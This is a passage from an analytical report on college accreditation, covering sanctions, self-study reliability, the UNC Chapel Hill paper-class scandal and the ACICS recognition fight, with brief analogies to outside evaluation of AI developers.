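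The closest evidence comes from Chile and concerns colleges seeking accreditation for the first time. Chile's national commission accredits individual degree programs as well as universities, and most programs can choose whether to apply. In a preliminary draft, *Signaling Quality or Gaming the System?*, Molina and Valdebenito (2025) used data from 2007 to 2018 on 1,090 such programs, 782 of which gained accreditation in that period.

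In the years just before their first review, programs raised the share of students who graduated on time, a figure that reviewers examine. But Molina and Valdebenito found no major investment in buildings or teaching staff, and they call the improvement "window dressing". That may be too harsh, because although a program can raise its figure by lowering standards, it can also do so by scheduling required courses more sensibly, which helps students and costs little. To tell which happened, we would need to know how much the graduates had learned.

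Accreditation then raised first-choice applications by 10.2 percent and enrollment by 7.3 percent, with similar effects among low-income students. The effect was weaker in fields such as medicine and education, where the law requires accreditation and applicants therefore learn less about a program from it. Accreditation in the United States is similar, because almost every college needs it. An American applicant learns little from a college being accredited, and perhaps more from the rarer news that it is on probation.

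### Publicity, money and milder penalties

The for-profit colleges near a sanctioned rival provide some of the best evidence that bad publicity alone can reduce enrollment. They lost 2 percent of their students even though they kept their federal aid and the sanction did not change their prices. That loss came from being associated with the sanctioned college, so a college that is itself the subject of the bad news should lose more. Burnett's estimates of 5 to 10 percent fit that expectation, although some of the declines he found may have other causes.

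Publicity can work only if applicants see the information and understand it. In a fact sheet on sanctions, the Center for American Progress found that accreditors use different names for similar sanctions and that some don't reveal why they imposed one. According to a notice on SACSCOC's *June 2026 Accreditation Actions and Public Disclosure Statements* (2026), SACSCOC updates or deletes a college's disclosure statement when the college's status changes. Dashboards are even harder to use because applicants must decide for themselves whether a figure is bad. This may partly explain why dashboards had such small effects. Brookings' *Accountability in higher education after deregulation* also treats disclosure as necessary but insufficient to protect students.

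Evaluators of AI developers also depend mostly on publicity. The college studies suggest that evaluators would have more influence by publishing a clear finding about a named company than by releasing a set of measurements. But businesses choosing an AI model may not react the way students choosing a college do.

Losing federal aid had a much larger effect than publicity, but the 68 percent fall in enrollment had several causes. The sanction raised the price for students, revealed that many earlier students could not repay their loans, and led some schools to close. Because the study measures where students went, it is stronger evidence that withdrawing money moves students out of weak colleges than that it improves those colleges. The sanction worked as well as it did because most of the students had a cheaper public college nearby.

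Accreditors already have a milder penalty, a warning or probation, and it seems to hurt colleges enough to matter. But nobody sets the size of the loss, which depends on local news coverage and on how many other colleges applicants can choose from. The loss may also come two years later, when the college has already fixed the problem. A partial cut in federal aid, like the 10 percent cut Klasik and Hutt proposed, would let a regulator choose the size and timing of the penalty. None of these studies estimates the effect of such a cut. A college might cover it from its own budget, and then applicants would notice nothing and the pressure would fall on the people who run the college.

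## How much a self-study reveals: interviews, surveys and documents

A commission can only act on problems it knows about, and its first account of a college comes from the college itself. A self-study helps a reader tell a sound college from an unsound one only if the unsound college would have trouble writing an equally good report.

Suppose that an accreditor oversees 1,000 colleges, 100 of them unsound, and that 95 percent of the sound colleges and 80 percent of the unsound ones can write a satisfactory self-study.

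| Invented figures | Sound | Unsound | Share unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All colleges | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Satisfactory report | 855 | 80 | 8.6% |
| Unsatisfactory report | 45 | 20 | 30.8% |

Before opening the report, a reviewer should put the chance that a college is unsound at 10 percent. A satisfactory report lowers it only to 8.6 percent, because 80 of the 935 satisfactory reports come from unsound colleges. Such a report multiplies the odds that the college is unsound by 80/95, or about 0.84. This number is the likelihood ratio, and a ratio of exactly 1 would mean that the report carried no information. An unsatisfactory report is much more informative, since it triples the estimate, but 80 of the 100 unsound colleges never write one. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer's system card or risk report if a careless company can write a satisfactory one almost as easily as a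 careful company can.

Nobody knows what percentage of colleges and programs supply adequate evidence of student learning. A 2018 survey of 64 accreditors for the Council for Higher Education Accreditation (CHEA), an association that recognizes accreditors, found that they thought most did (CHEA, *Accreditation and Student Learning Outcomes*, 2019). This could mean that most colleges are good or that the requirement is easy to meet.

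### What lecturers would show outsiders

People who write self-studies can say how candid they intend to be. For *Professionals freaking out* (2009), Van Kemenade and Hardjono surveyed lecturers in the Netherlands and Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Accreditation there is compulsory and covers individual degree programs. A program that fails may have to stop admitting students until it meets the standards.

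For *Certification, Accreditation and the professional*, Van Kemenade first approached 63 lecturers in the podiatry, marketing and drama departments of Fontys University of Applied Sciences, all of which were writing their self-evaluations at the time, and 31 replied. A short online questionnaire then went to 1,500 lecturers at similar institutions, and 365 answered. Of these, 88 percent said accreditation increased their workload, 68 percent said it increased stress, and about 80 percent said they needed help from quality specialists. They split almost evenly on whether they would choose accreditation if they had the choice. Because three quarters of the sample did not reply, these figures may overstate or understate the discontent.

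The last stage was a Delphi study, in which a panel rates a set of statements, discusses them and rates a revised set. Thirty lecturers, managers, quality managers and accreditation staff took part in the first round, and 23 in the second. In the first round, the panel gave 6.3 out of 10 to the statement that lecturers should be willing to show their program's weaknesses. The revised statement was that lecturers should show these weaknesses "internally, but not externally", and the lecturers gave it 9. Only five lecturers rated it, so the score means little by itself, but the people who supply the reviewers' evidence were openly agreeing that they should not show weaknesses to outsiders.

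Panel members also said that the severe consequences led to window dressing. The researchers call this risk "dramaturgical compliance", in which staff put on the performance that reviewers expect and then carry on as before. It is closely related to Meyer and Rowan's decoupling.

*A critique of the use of self-evaluation in a compulsory accreditation system* (Van Kemenade and Hardjono, 2010) concluded that self-evaluation can be a powerful tool for improvement inside an institution but is unreliable as a tool of control. A program that wants to improve has to look for its weaknesses and describe them frankly. If an outsider can use that description to close the program, its staff have a reason to look less hard and write more guardedly. Van Kemenade would therefore separate the two purposes. A system of control could impose severe penalties, but it would send skilled auditors to investigate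 rather than ask for a self-evaluation. A system for improvement would rely on dialogue with peers and leave the professionals in charge of the process.

The research gives better evidence of a motive to hide weaknesses than of how often programs hide them, because it didn't compare any self-evaluation with the program's actual state. Van Kemenade presents the conclusions about what makes professionals cooperate as hypotheses for further testing. But lecturers in the first survey were fairly willing to put effort into accreditation, scoring their willingness at 3.9 out of 5.

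### Sham classes at Chapel Hill

We can check a college's account of itself only if somebody later established the facts, as happened at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, a leading public university. Wainstein, Jay and Kukowski (2014), lawyers whom the university had hired to investigate, found in *Investigation of Irregular Classes in the Department of African and Afro-American Studies* that the department had offered classes without any teaching from 1993 to 2011. Their team interviewed 126 people and searched 1.6 million emails and other documents.

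Deborah Crowder, the department's secretary and administrator, ran the scheme. She enrolled students, gave them a topic and collected a single paper, which she graded generously and mostly without reading it through. Julius Nyang'oro, the department's chair, went along with this and offered a few such classes himself after Crowder retired in 2009. Both wanted to help struggling students, especially athletes. More than 3,100 students took at least one of these "paper classes". Some of the classes were independent studies, and 188 were listed as ordinary lecture courses. The average grade was 3.62 out of 4, compared with 3.28 in the department's regular classes. Athletes made up about 4 percent of undergraduates but 47 percent of enrollments in the classes listed as lectures.

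The university went through many reviews in those 18 years, several of them based on self-study. UNC Libraries holds the records of the 1993–1995 self-study, and UNC Athletics (2004) describes the two certifications by the NCAA, which governs college sports.

| Review | Dates | Outcome, or why it missed the classes |
|---|---|---|
| University self-study and accreditor's visit | 1993–95 | The scheme was just beginning |
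| NCAA certification of athletics, based on self-evaluation | 1994–95 and 1999–2000 | "Substantial compliance" both times |
| Outside review of departments | Every five years | Covered only departments with graduate programs, which this one lacked |
| Peer review of tenured professors | Every five years | Exempted department chairs |
| Reappointment of the chair | 1997, 2002, 2007 | Deans interviewed the faculty, mainly to learn whether anyone objected or wanted the job |
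| Accreditor's full review | 2005–06 | Accreditation reaffirmed |

The last of these is the best test. The accreditor was SACSCOC, whose sanctions Burnett studied. The university sent it a compliance report in September 2005. In April 2006 nine administrators from peer institutions, led by the president of the University of Georgia, spent three days on campus, according to The Daily Tar Heel (2006), the student newspaper. In January 2007 SACSCOC's president, Belle Wheelan, told the university that the commission had reaffirmed its accreditation. Wheelan (2007) added, "No additional report was requested." By then the paper classes had been running for 13 years, and they continued for more than four years afterward.

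At about the time of that review, in 2005 or 2006, a university administrator learned that Nyang'oro was the listed instructor for about 300 independent studies a year, according to Wainstein and colleagues. She asked him to reduce the number but did not ask how he could teach so many. Wainstein and colleagues concluded that she would have discovered the scheme if she had asked. She told them she did not remember hearing such concerns. The university has since limited each professor to two independent study students per session.

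A lawsuit and a leaked transcript finally exposed the classes, according to *Review of courses in the Department of African and Afro-American Studies* (Hartlyn and Andrews, 2012), the university's first report on the department. In July 2011 a football player whom the NCAA had ruled ineligible sued to get back on the team. He attached to his complaint a paper for a Swahili class, with Nyang'oro's name on the cover, and reporters soon found apparent plagiarism in it. The next month a reporter asked about the leaked transcript, which showed that a new student had earned a B+ in one of Nyang'oro's advanced courses the summer before he took Basic Writing. A dean questioned Nyang'oro, who said that he had never taught the Swahili class.

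In fairness to the accreditor, the scheme was a small part of a large university. A later inquiry led by James Martin, a former governor of the state, counted 172,580 course sections between 1994 and 2012, so the 188 sham lecture classes were roughly one in 900. A visiting team that picked 100 sections at random would have had about a 10 percent chance of including one. The university was sound in most other respects, and Wainstein and colleagues found no other department with classes like these. We also can't infer from one failure how many problems self-studies catch. But the case does show that a university can go smoothly through a self-study, a peer visit and a reaffirmation while thousands of its students take classes that nobody teaches.

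### What the university told its accreditor

The university sent its next reports to SACSCOC after the scandal had broken, so ignorance is less likely to explain what they left out. SACSCOC began asking questions in 2012 and sent a special committee to the campus in April 2013. Kane's *Accrediting agency* (2014) reports that the university blamed the fraud on Crowder and Nyang'oro alone and denied that hundreds of students had registered for anomalous courses. SACSCOC accepted this account. The Daily Tar Heel's *Accrediting agency to monitor UNC, not sanction it* (2013) reported in June 2013 that SACSCOC had chosen to monitor the university for a year instead of sanctioning it.

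Wainstein and colleagues reported in October 2014 that they had counted 3,906 enrollments in the lecture-style classes during Crowder's time alone. They also found that academic counselors for athletes had steered players into the classes, and that at least three other professors in the department had some knowledge of the scheme.

SACSCOC wrote to the university again that November, in a letter that the UNC General Alumni Association quoted at length. Cheryl Cardell, SACSCOC's vice president, wrote that the university "was not diligent in providing information to the Committee". At least two people the committee had interviewed appeared to have had concerns or knowledge that they didn't mention. Wheelan made the same complaint to The Daily Tar Heel (2014), saying that people who knew about the fraud "were not forthcoming".

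The university disagreed and maintained in its January 2015 reply, which the UNC General Alumni Association also reported, that it had "provided the Committee with the information it sought". Both sides could be right, because the committee could seek only what it knew to ask about, and in 2013 most of what it knew came from the university.

Part of the gap also has innocent explanations. Crowder and Nyang'oro refused interviews until a criminal investigation was over, so the university could not have learned everything in 2013. Wainstein and colleagues found no evidence that the university's leaders tried to obscure the facts, and attributed their slow response to inexperience, disbelief and a failure to see how large the problem was. But the university could have learned more if it had given Martin a deadline long enough for a full search of staff emails.

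In June 2015 SACSCOC put the university on probation for failing seven standards, the first of which was integrity. According to the UNC General Alumni Association, Wheelan said it was the first time in her ten years at SACSCOC that it had put an institution on probation over academic integrity. The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC maintains accreditation after scandal* (2016) reported that the probation ended a year later.

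A later dispute shows how much an organization's account of itself can depend on the audience. In its 2015 reply to SACSCOC, the university called the classes "academic fraud". The NCAA was also investigating, and its rules left it to each university to decide whether academic fraud had occurred. At a closed hearing in August 2017, the university defended the classes as consistent with its policies and called the earlier phrase a typographical error. This account of the hearing is the NCAA panel's, as described in News & Record's *UNC Accreditor Reinvestigates 'Paper' Classes* (2017), and no public transcript exists to check it against. The panel said it was "troubled by the university's shifting positions", according to Fortune (2017), but it could not conclude that the university had broken academic rules, according to the NCAA's *Infractions panel could not conclude academic violations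 in North Carolina case* (2017). Admitting fraud had helped show the accreditor that the university took the matter seriously, but the same admission could have brought NCAA penalties.

### Whether colleges learn from writing one

Defenders of self-study can accept all this and still argue that its main purpose is to help the college learn about itself. If 77 people at Fresno State spend months examining their university, they may find and fix problems that never appear in the report.

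Some of the Dutch evidence supports this. The five lecturers in the second Delphi round gave 7.6 out of 10 to the statement that accreditation had value inside the institution, and 5 to the statement that it had value outside. Van Kemenade also reviewed research on ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. Organizations that sought certification for their own reasons tended to improve internally and to gain in their dealings with outsiders. Those that sought it because of outside pressure mostly gained only in their dealings with outsiders. An American college that needs federal aid is under outside pressure to seek accreditation, whether or not its leaders also want to improve the college.

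Learning also depends on who writes the report. The same five lecturers gave 7.4 to the statement that accreditation had become more the business of quality managers than of lecturers. If specialists write the report, lecturers may learn little from it.

Chapel Hill is a hard case for the defenders. It completed a lengthy self-study in 1995 and a compliance report ten years later, and its leaders didn't learn about the paper classes from either, though they may have learned other useful things. Course records already contained information about these classes, and counselors, professors and at least one administrator knew about them. Harry Watson, a history professor, said that "administrators were able to find out if they had taken the initiative" (WRAL, *UNC Af-Am chair avoided peer, departmental review*). Wainstein and colleagues traced the failure partly to a culture of trust, in which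 administrators left departments alone to protect academic freedom. Those habits would also shape a self-study, because people who avoid investigating their colleagues are unlikely to start when an accreditor asks.

In 2012 the university's College of Arts and Sciences began a new round of reviews in which every department wrote a self-study, hosted outside reviewers and then met with the dean. Professors from three other universities visited the former African and Afro-American Studies department in 2014 and found "enormous progress", including a new curriculum and a more open way of running the department. But the department already had a new chair and was under intense scrutiny, so we can't credit the self-study with that progress. The Chilean programs that raised their on-time graduation rates before a first review are better evidence that preparing for reviewers can change an institution,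 at least in what the reviewers will see.

A stronger test would compare colleges that have just finished a self-study with similar colleges whose next one is several years away. The comparison should include problems the reviewers did not plan to examine, since a college that had really learned about itself would fix those too.

If learning is the main benefit, an accreditor could ask each college to do a candid study and keep it private, and separately require the facts needed for control. But nobody outside the college could tell whether the study was any good, or whether the college had done one.

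### Making a self-report more informative

Accreditors can't give up self-reports entirely, because the college has the records, but they can make the report harder for an unsound college to complete. In the opening example, if only 30 percent of unsound colleges could write a satisfactory report, the chance that a college with a satisfactory report was unsound would fall from 10 percent to 3.4 percent, rather than to 8.6 percent.

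Fixed questions help if they ask for facts. SACSCOC already had a fixed list when it reviewed Chapel Hill. The Medical University of South Carolina, which SACSCOC reviewed in the same period, told its staff that the university had to respond to 14 core requirements and 61 comprehensive standards with "complete, candid answers" (MUSC). But a college can answer a standard on academic policies by describing its policies. If SACSCOC had asked for the name of every instructor with more than 20 independent studies in a year, Chapel Hill would have had to name Nyang'oro or give a false answer. Some questions are too general to be worth asking. In a form that St. Petersburg College reproduced, SACSCOC starts with the principle that a college "operates with integrity in all matters" and tells the college not to address it. That seems sensible, since every college would claim to comply.

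According to the CHEA survey, colleges most often gave their accreditors graduation rates, student surveys and job placement rates as evidence. A minority of accreditors discouraged or prohibited some kinds of evidence, most commonly course grades and indirect measures such as student satisfaction. At Chapel Hill, the classes with no teaching had the higher average grade, which shows why grades are poor evidence.

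Raw data let a reviewer look for problems that the college has not noticed or mentioned. Martin's team screened all 172,580 course sections for warning signs and identified 216 in the department as proven or potential anomalies, even though Crowder and Nyang'oro wouldn't talk to them. The screening wrongly included some legitimate courses connected with study abroad, and it dated the start of the scheme to 1997, four years late. Martin also concluded that athletes were no more common in the suspect classes than in the department's other courses, but Wainstein and colleagues found that athletes made up 48 percent of enrollments in the irregular classes and 8 percent in the regular ones. So data are most useful for deciding where to ask questions. The university now reviews any class in which at least 20 percent of the students are athletes. It also makes random checks that classes are meeting,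 which are a useful backup because anyone who knows the 20 percent rule can try to stay just below it.

Penalties for omission have to be heavier than penalties for disclosure, or a college does better by keeping quiet. SACSCOC's treatment of Chapel Hill roughly fit this principle. In 2013, after the university had reported problems and promised to fix them, SACSCOC imposed no sanction. In 2015, after learning how much the first account had left out, it put the university on probation. The larger scale of the fraud also contributed to the probation, so comparing the two decisions doesn't show how much of the penalty was for the omission. Heavier penalties also can't deter omissions that nobody discovers. They might even encourage a college's leaders to avoid looking for problems, unless the accreditor also requires them to show which records they searched.

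Staff need a way to tell reviewers what the official report leaves out. SACSCOC sends a college a letter of inquiry "when anything hits the media" that suggests a violation, according to remarks by Wheelan that Foxx (2023), then chair of the House education committee, quoted in a letter to the accreditor. At Chapel Hill, 18 years passed before a reporter exposed the irregular classes. A confidential channel might have alerted the accreditor sooner, since many counselors and some professors knew that the classes were odd. Reviewers could also choose for themselves whom to interview. For the 2013 visit, the university worked with SACSCOC's staff on the meeting agendas.

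Even so, a channel is useful only if people want to speak, and several people at Chapel Hill had decided not to ask questions about classes they suspected. Wainstein and colleagues got further partly because the university used its authority to back them. When a former student who held a position connected to the university refused an interview, the chancellor's office sent word that he would lose it, and he agreed to talk. An accreditor can't dismiss a college's staff, but it could require colleges to back its reviewers in the same way.

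## The accreditor of Corinthian and ITT Tech

The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) had less of an excuse than Chapel Hill's accreditor, which could say that nobody had told it about the paper classes. Education Department staff said that ACICS left colleges accredited after a state regulator and its own visiting teams had supplied evidence that those colleges were reporting false or poor results. Two of the largest chains it oversaw, Corinthian Colleges and ITT Technical Institute (ITT Tech), closed in 2015 and 2016. Over the next six years the department withdrew ACICS's recognition, restored it and withdrew it again. The hearings and lawsuits left an unusually full record of how an accreditor can fail.

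### An accreditor run by its members

Business college owners in the upper Midwest founded ACICS in 1912, according to *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery by Anthony Bieda for ACICS to NACIQI* (2016), a statement by its acting head. By 2016 it oversaw 237 institutions, mostly for-profit, with about 361,000 students. Member fees funded it, and 15 unpaid commissioners decided which colleges to accredit.

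ProPublica's *Who's Regulating For-Profit Schools* found that two thirds of the commissioners who had served since 2010 were executives of for-profit colleges during their terms, and a third came from colleges facing consumer-protection lawsuits, state investigations or federal financial monitoring. Corinthian's assistant vice president for accreditation was a commissioner until 2013. Beth Wilson, its executive vice president, became one in 2014, less than three months after California sued the company over false job-placement figures. The suit alleged that Wilson had ordered employees to alter the figures. Two managers from ITT Tech also served, one until 2011 and the other until 2014.

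Federal rules allowed all of this because they require only a small fraction of commissioners to come from outside the industry. ACICS said that commissioners never took part in decisions about their own colleges. That removes only the most direct conflict of interest, since commissioners still judged similar companies.

Members also helped design the checks on themselves. *ACICS Must Go* (Miller, 2016), a Center for American Progress report that urged the government to end ACICS's recognition, found that 11 institutions had advised ACICS on how to verify job placements. Seven of them had faced legal trouble over their placement rates, though none had admitted wrongdoing. Someone from Corinthian helped present the resulting process.

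### What investigators alleged

Corinthian received about $1.4 billion a year in federal aid. California sued it in October 2013 and later won a $1.1 billion judgment. The court found that Corinthian's published placement rates had been false, misleading or inconsistent with the rules since at least 2009. It also found that Corinthian had run millions of advertisements for programs it did not offer in California, such as ultrasound technician training. The California Attorney General's Office (2016) reported these findings in a letter urging the Education Department to stop recognizing ACICS.

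Some of the published job placement rates were far too high. According to WFDD's *Corinthian Colleges Misled Students Job Placement Investigation Finds*, an accounting program in Florida claimed in 2010 that 92 percent of its graduates had found jobs, when the true figure was 12 percent. A medical assistant program in Los Angeles claimed 85 percent in 2012, when the true figure was zero.

In June 2014 the Education Department delayed Corinthian's federal money because the company had not handed over placement data in time. Corinthian soon agreed to sell or close its campuses. None of the 59 campuses that ACICS oversaw lost accreditation, according to Ithaka S+R's *The Problems of Accreditation of For-Profit Institutions*.

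Investigators published the corrected rates only after the company had collapsed, so it would be unfair to judge ACICS as if it had known them. It is better to compare ACICS with the Accrediting Commission of Career Schools and Colleges (ACCSC), which accredited other Corinthian campuses. Miller compared the two accreditors' public records.

| Date | ACCSC | ACICS |
|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | Ordered a campus in Georgia to show cause over placement rates and other results, then questioned its data for 16 months | No public action |
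| 2013 | – | Renewed several campuses |
| By May 2014 | Required independent checks of at least 25 percent of placements | No public action |
| July to October 2014 | Warned all its Corinthian campuses and withdrew accreditation from two | No public action |
| November 2014 | – | Named two campuses to its "honor roll" |

ACCSC also did not withdraw accreditation from any Corinthian campus before the government acted. ACICS may have done more in private than the table shows. It told the Center for American Progress that 106 reviews of Corinthian campuses had found 31 issues at 22 campuses, and that the company had fixed nearly all of them. But ACICS refused to release the documents, even after the trustee for the bankrupt company gave permission.

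The allegations against ITT Tech built up over a longer period. A whistleblower sued in 2007, alleging false claims for federal aid. A Senate committee began an investigation in 2010 and found that the company recruited aggressively and that many students left without a degree. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later sued over what it called predatory lending, and a dozen state attorneys general opened investigations in 2014. ITT Tech admitted no wrongdoing. ACICS named 22 ITT Tech campuses to its honor roll between 2009 and 2011 and did not sanction the company until April 2016, when it issued an order to show cause. ITT Tech closed later that year.

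### How ACICS checked job placements

ACICS required every college and program to place at least 60 percent of its graduates in jobs. Its visiting teams called graduates and employers to check the figures. On a 2014 visit to a California campus of Westwood College, which appeared to have several hundred students in the programs under review, the team made 18 calls and got through on eight.

The case of Computer Systems Institute, a college with campuses in Illinois and Massachusetts, shows that small samples were only part of the problem. Miller reports that ACICS tried to verify 15 of 255 placements from a health care program and 6 of 56 from a business program. The Education Department later found that 42 of the health care graduates and 13 of the business graduates supposedly worked for companies that did not exist. If ACICS had picked its 21 graduates at random, it would have had about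 a 99 percent chance of including at least one of those 55. Either the selection wasn't random, or the callers checked a false placement and failed to recognize it, as could happen if no one followed up on an unanswered call.

ACICS had known for years that its checks needed work. Department staff found 12 areas of noncompliance in 2011, and ACICS promised to have outsiders verify placements. The department renewed its recognition in 2013 because of its progress. ACICS then decided that outside verifiers cost too much and gave the job to an employee. The new program did not start until January 2016; ACICS said it had spent 2014 and 2015 testing the method. Steve Porcelli, who led the department's review, gave ACICS some credit for raising its weakest standards after 2011 and for screening colleges' figures by computer. False placements fell sharply when the screening began.

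### The hearing of June 2016

ACICS defended itself before NACIQI, the federal advisory committee on accreditors, when its recognition came up for renewal. ACICS's president, Albert Gray, had already resigned. He had told senators that the inquiries into Corinthian were only investigations, and that without outcomes "we don't have any evidence to take any kind of action", according to ProPublica's *Head of Accreditor for For-Profit Colleges Leaves Amid Growing Scrutiny*.

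Bieda, Gray's temporary successor, was more conciliatory. According to the NACIQI (2016) transcript, he said that ACICS "would have done things differently" with hindsight. He said it had required colleges under investigation to report on their cases at least three times a year, and that state attorneys general had asked for many documents but almost never followed up. Bieda also argued that the department had changed its expectations since 2013, and that ACICS's methods suited a college with a few branches better than a chain with 120. In his prepared remarks, he pointed out that 74 percent of undergraduates at ACICS colleges received Pell Grants, which may explain some of the colleges' poor results but not false reports.

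ACICS asked for one more year and described many reforms. It had stopped taking new applicants, created an ethics board with a majority of outsiders, and added a reviewer to every visit solely to check data. A group for at-risk colleges had made seven special visits in two months, some unannounced. ACICS also surveyed staff and students before each visit and had collected about 4,000 comments, some of which led to findings. The survey gave them a way to reach reviewers that people at Chapel Hill lacked, although ACICS relied on each college's own administrators to send it out.

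Department staff found ACICS out of compliance with 21 criteria. They praised its new standards but doubted it could put them into practice within 12 months, the most the rules allowed. One reviewer said the old standards had also been "perfectly fine", but applying them to Corinthian had been "a complete failure".

Some committee members suspected a double standard. Anne Neal pointed out that SACSCOC had missed the scandal at Chapel Hill until the press reported it, and had faced no such penalty. Staff replied that they had received far more information about ACICS than about any other accreditor. NACIQI's *Report of the Meeting* (2016) records a 10-to-3 vote to withdraw ACICS's recognition.

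### Termination and restoration

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | A senior department official withdraws recognition, and ACICS appeals |
| December 2016 | Education Secretary John King rejects the appeal, and ACICS sues |
| Early 2017 | Judge Reggie Walton refuses to block the termination |
| March 2018 | Walton orders the department to reconsider |
| April 2018 | Secretary Betsy DeVos restores recognition during a new review |
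| November 2018 | DeVos continues recognition, with conditions |
| June 2021 | A senior official withdraws recognition again, and ACICS appeals |
| August 2022 | Deputy Secretary Cindy Marten makes the termination final |

Cooley's *ED Senior Department Official Terminates Federal Recognition of ACICS* (2016) explains that an accreditor's lawsuit does not suspend its loss of recognition unless a court orders the suspension. ACICS therefore asked Walton for such an order. He refused because ACICS had shown neither that King had abused his discretion nor that ACICS would suffer irreparable harm. The EDU Ledger's *Court Rules Against Accrediting Agency of ITT Tech, Corinthian Colleges* reports that he relied heavily on testimony from ACICS's own interim president, Roger Williams, that ACICS had substantial weaknesses and needed a "change agent". He also cited testimony that ACICS had "substantial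 reserves".

A year later the same judge ruled partly in ACICS's favor, this time on whether the department had followed the law in reaching its decision. In 2016 officials had asked ACICS for extra evidence, received tens of thousands of pages and then decided the case without considering them. Walton found that the department had also ignored evidence about the new placement checks, even though it appeared to contradict King's view of ACICS's progress. The ruling means that the 2016 findings rest on an incomplete record, though it did not declare ACICS a competent accreditor.

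The official who reviewed the full file for DeVos concluded that ACICS met 19 of the 21 criteria and had probably met many of them in 2016. The two it failed concerned the competence of its representatives and its handling of conflicts of interest. The U.S. Department of Education's *Corrected Senior Department Official's Response to ACICS* (2018) accuses the earlier decision-makers of "government strong-arming". It also argues that the department had never defined how much evidence an accreditor must supply, so an analyst might accept one document as enough in one case and find four insufficient in another.

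That year, career staff had drafted an analysis of a separate ACICS application that found violations of 57 criteria, according to The Century Foundation's *Internal Dept. of Education Analysis Shows ACICS In Violation With 57 Criteria*. The official set the draft aside because ACICS had not had a chance to correct it and because a new applicant must meet more criteria. Those are fair reasons to discount the number, but the gap between 57 failures and two suggests that a verdict on an accreditor can depend heavily on who is judging.

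### Reagan National University

In February 2020, USA Today reported that it had found no evidence of students, faculty or classrooms at Reagan National University, a college in South Dakota that ACICS had accredited. The department, still under DeVos, opened an inquiry nine days later. It was already examining ACICS's compliance and finances.

The inquiries ended in the second termination, which the U.S. Department of Education (2021) set out in a letter to ACICS. Department staff had found 12 instances of noncompliance with seven criteria, and five of the 12 came from the Reagan inquiry. ACICS had too few staff or too little money, its representatives were inadequately trained, and its monitoring was poor. Its site visits had gathered too little information to tell whether the university met ACICS's standards, and it had not based its decisions on those standards.

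This case is more damaging than Corinthian in one respect, because verifying thousands of job placements is hard, but a visitor should be able to tell whether a university has classrooms. It also came after the reforms ACICS had promised in 2016, and after an official had vouched for them. When the final decision came in August 2022, Higher Ed Dive quoted a senior official who said the department had acted because ACICS kept failing to meet minimum standards, not because of its history with Corinthian and ITT Tech.

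### Eighteen months to find another accreditor

When an accreditor loses recognition, the U.S. Department of Education can let that accreditor's colleges keep federal aid for up to 18 months while they look for a new accreditor. The department's *Education Department Establishes Enhanced Federal Aid Participation Requirements for ACICS-accredited Colleges* lists the conditions for keeping the aid. In December 2016, each college had ten days to accept them and 30 days to submit a plan for its students to finish elsewhere if it closed. A college that fell behind in its search could face limits on new enrollment and have to post a financial guarantee.

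Members of NACIQI had worried that even a good college might not get through another accreditor's process in time. Staff thought five or six accreditors could take some of the colleges. They expected strong colleges to move quickly and weak ones to struggle, partly because a new accreditor would have to justify accepting a college under sanction. In early 2017 Williams testified that about 80 of more than 200 domestic colleges had left ACICS or planned to.

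The 18 months would have run out in June 2018, but DeVos restored recognition in April, so the remaining colleges no longer had to leave the accreditor. One large chain, Education Corporation of America, closed abruptly at the end of that year. Student Defense (2022), an advocacy group, blames the restoration for millions of dollars in losses to taxpayers. The restoration kept federal money flowing to the chain, but an earlier cutoff might also have closed it with students halfway through their programs.

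By August 2022 ACICS had only about two dozen institutions, with 3,800 students, and these were given another 18 months to find a new accreditor. Those totals don't show how many of the others had found one and how many had closed. But if the stronger colleges left first, as staff had predicted, the first termination left ACICS with weaker members and less income to oversee them.

Removing a bad reviewer therefore works better when others can take over its work. ACICS's colleges had several other accreditors to turn to, but AI developers would have few alternatives if a specialist evaluator lost its standing.

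### Capture and the other explanations

The honor roll is the clearest sign of capture. ACICS gave 90 honor-roll awards to campuses of companies that faced state or federal investigations around the same time, and neither bad data nor fear of lawsuits required it to praise them. Its choice of standards also suited its members. Westwood College moved several campuses from ACCSC to ACICS in 2011, and ACCSC's director told Congress that Westwood had said it could not meet ACCSC's student achievement standards.

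HuffPost's *How For-Profit Colleges Stay In Business Despite Terrible Track Record* found that ACCSC also had a board full of for-profit executives, yet ACCSC pressed Corinthian harder than ACICS did. Industry control therefore can't be the whole explanation for ACICS's leniency. ACICS may have depended more on a few big companies, since the 17 companies under investigation received 52 percent of the federal aid that went to its colleges. Porcelli thought ACICS had deferred to the chains, but said he could not prove it.

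Fear of litigation constrained ACICS. Porcelli described colleges that went to court or whose lawyers used minor wording to get sanctions overturned on appeal. When ACICS tried to revoke Bristol University's accreditation in March 2016, a federal judge blocked it because the college would have had to close, according to Fortune's *This Watchdog of For-Profit Colleges Is in Danger of Getting Shut Down* (2016). But ACICS ordered Career Education Corporation to show cause in 2011, two years before the company settled with New York over its placement rates, and it sanctioned ITT Tech while lawsuits were still pending. Fear of litigation therefore better explains why ACICS seldom withdrew accreditation than why it seldom took milder steps.

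Poor data could explain why ACICS missed fraud, especially when a company set out to deceive it, but not why it failed to act on evidence it already had. The official who reviewed the case for DeVos added that graduates and employers have no duty to answer a verifier's questions, and that people can disagree about whether a job is in a graduate's field. But staff cited at least three cases in which authorities acted against colleges over false or low placement rates, while ACICS left the colleges accredited despite having "irrefutable evidence" of the same problem. Wisconsin's regulator had repeatedly sent ACICS copies of letters calling a college's figures unreliable.

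Weak staffing explains the accreditor's failures in its last years better than those before 2016. By 2021 the department's list of failures included staffing, money and training, but no longer included conflicts of interest. Before 2016 the accreditor had substantial reserves and could probably have paid for the outside verifiers it had promised. A shortage of staff can also result from capture, if members prefer low fees and light checks.

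These explanations overlap, and one case can't show how much each contributed. Miller, ACICS's harshest critic, acknowledged that the public record did not reveal whether the problem was its standards or its enforcement of them. The case also can't show how common such failures are, since ACICS attracted this scrutiny because its colleges collapsed. It does show that an accreditor can have acceptable written standards, a conflict-of-interest policy and federal recognition, and still approve colleges that deceive their students. To test for capture directly, researchers would need records of the commissioners' votes and the fees each member college paid. They could then check whether ACICS treated the colleges that paid it most, or supplied its commissioners, more leniently than others with similar problems.

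## Accreditors under pressure from courts and governments

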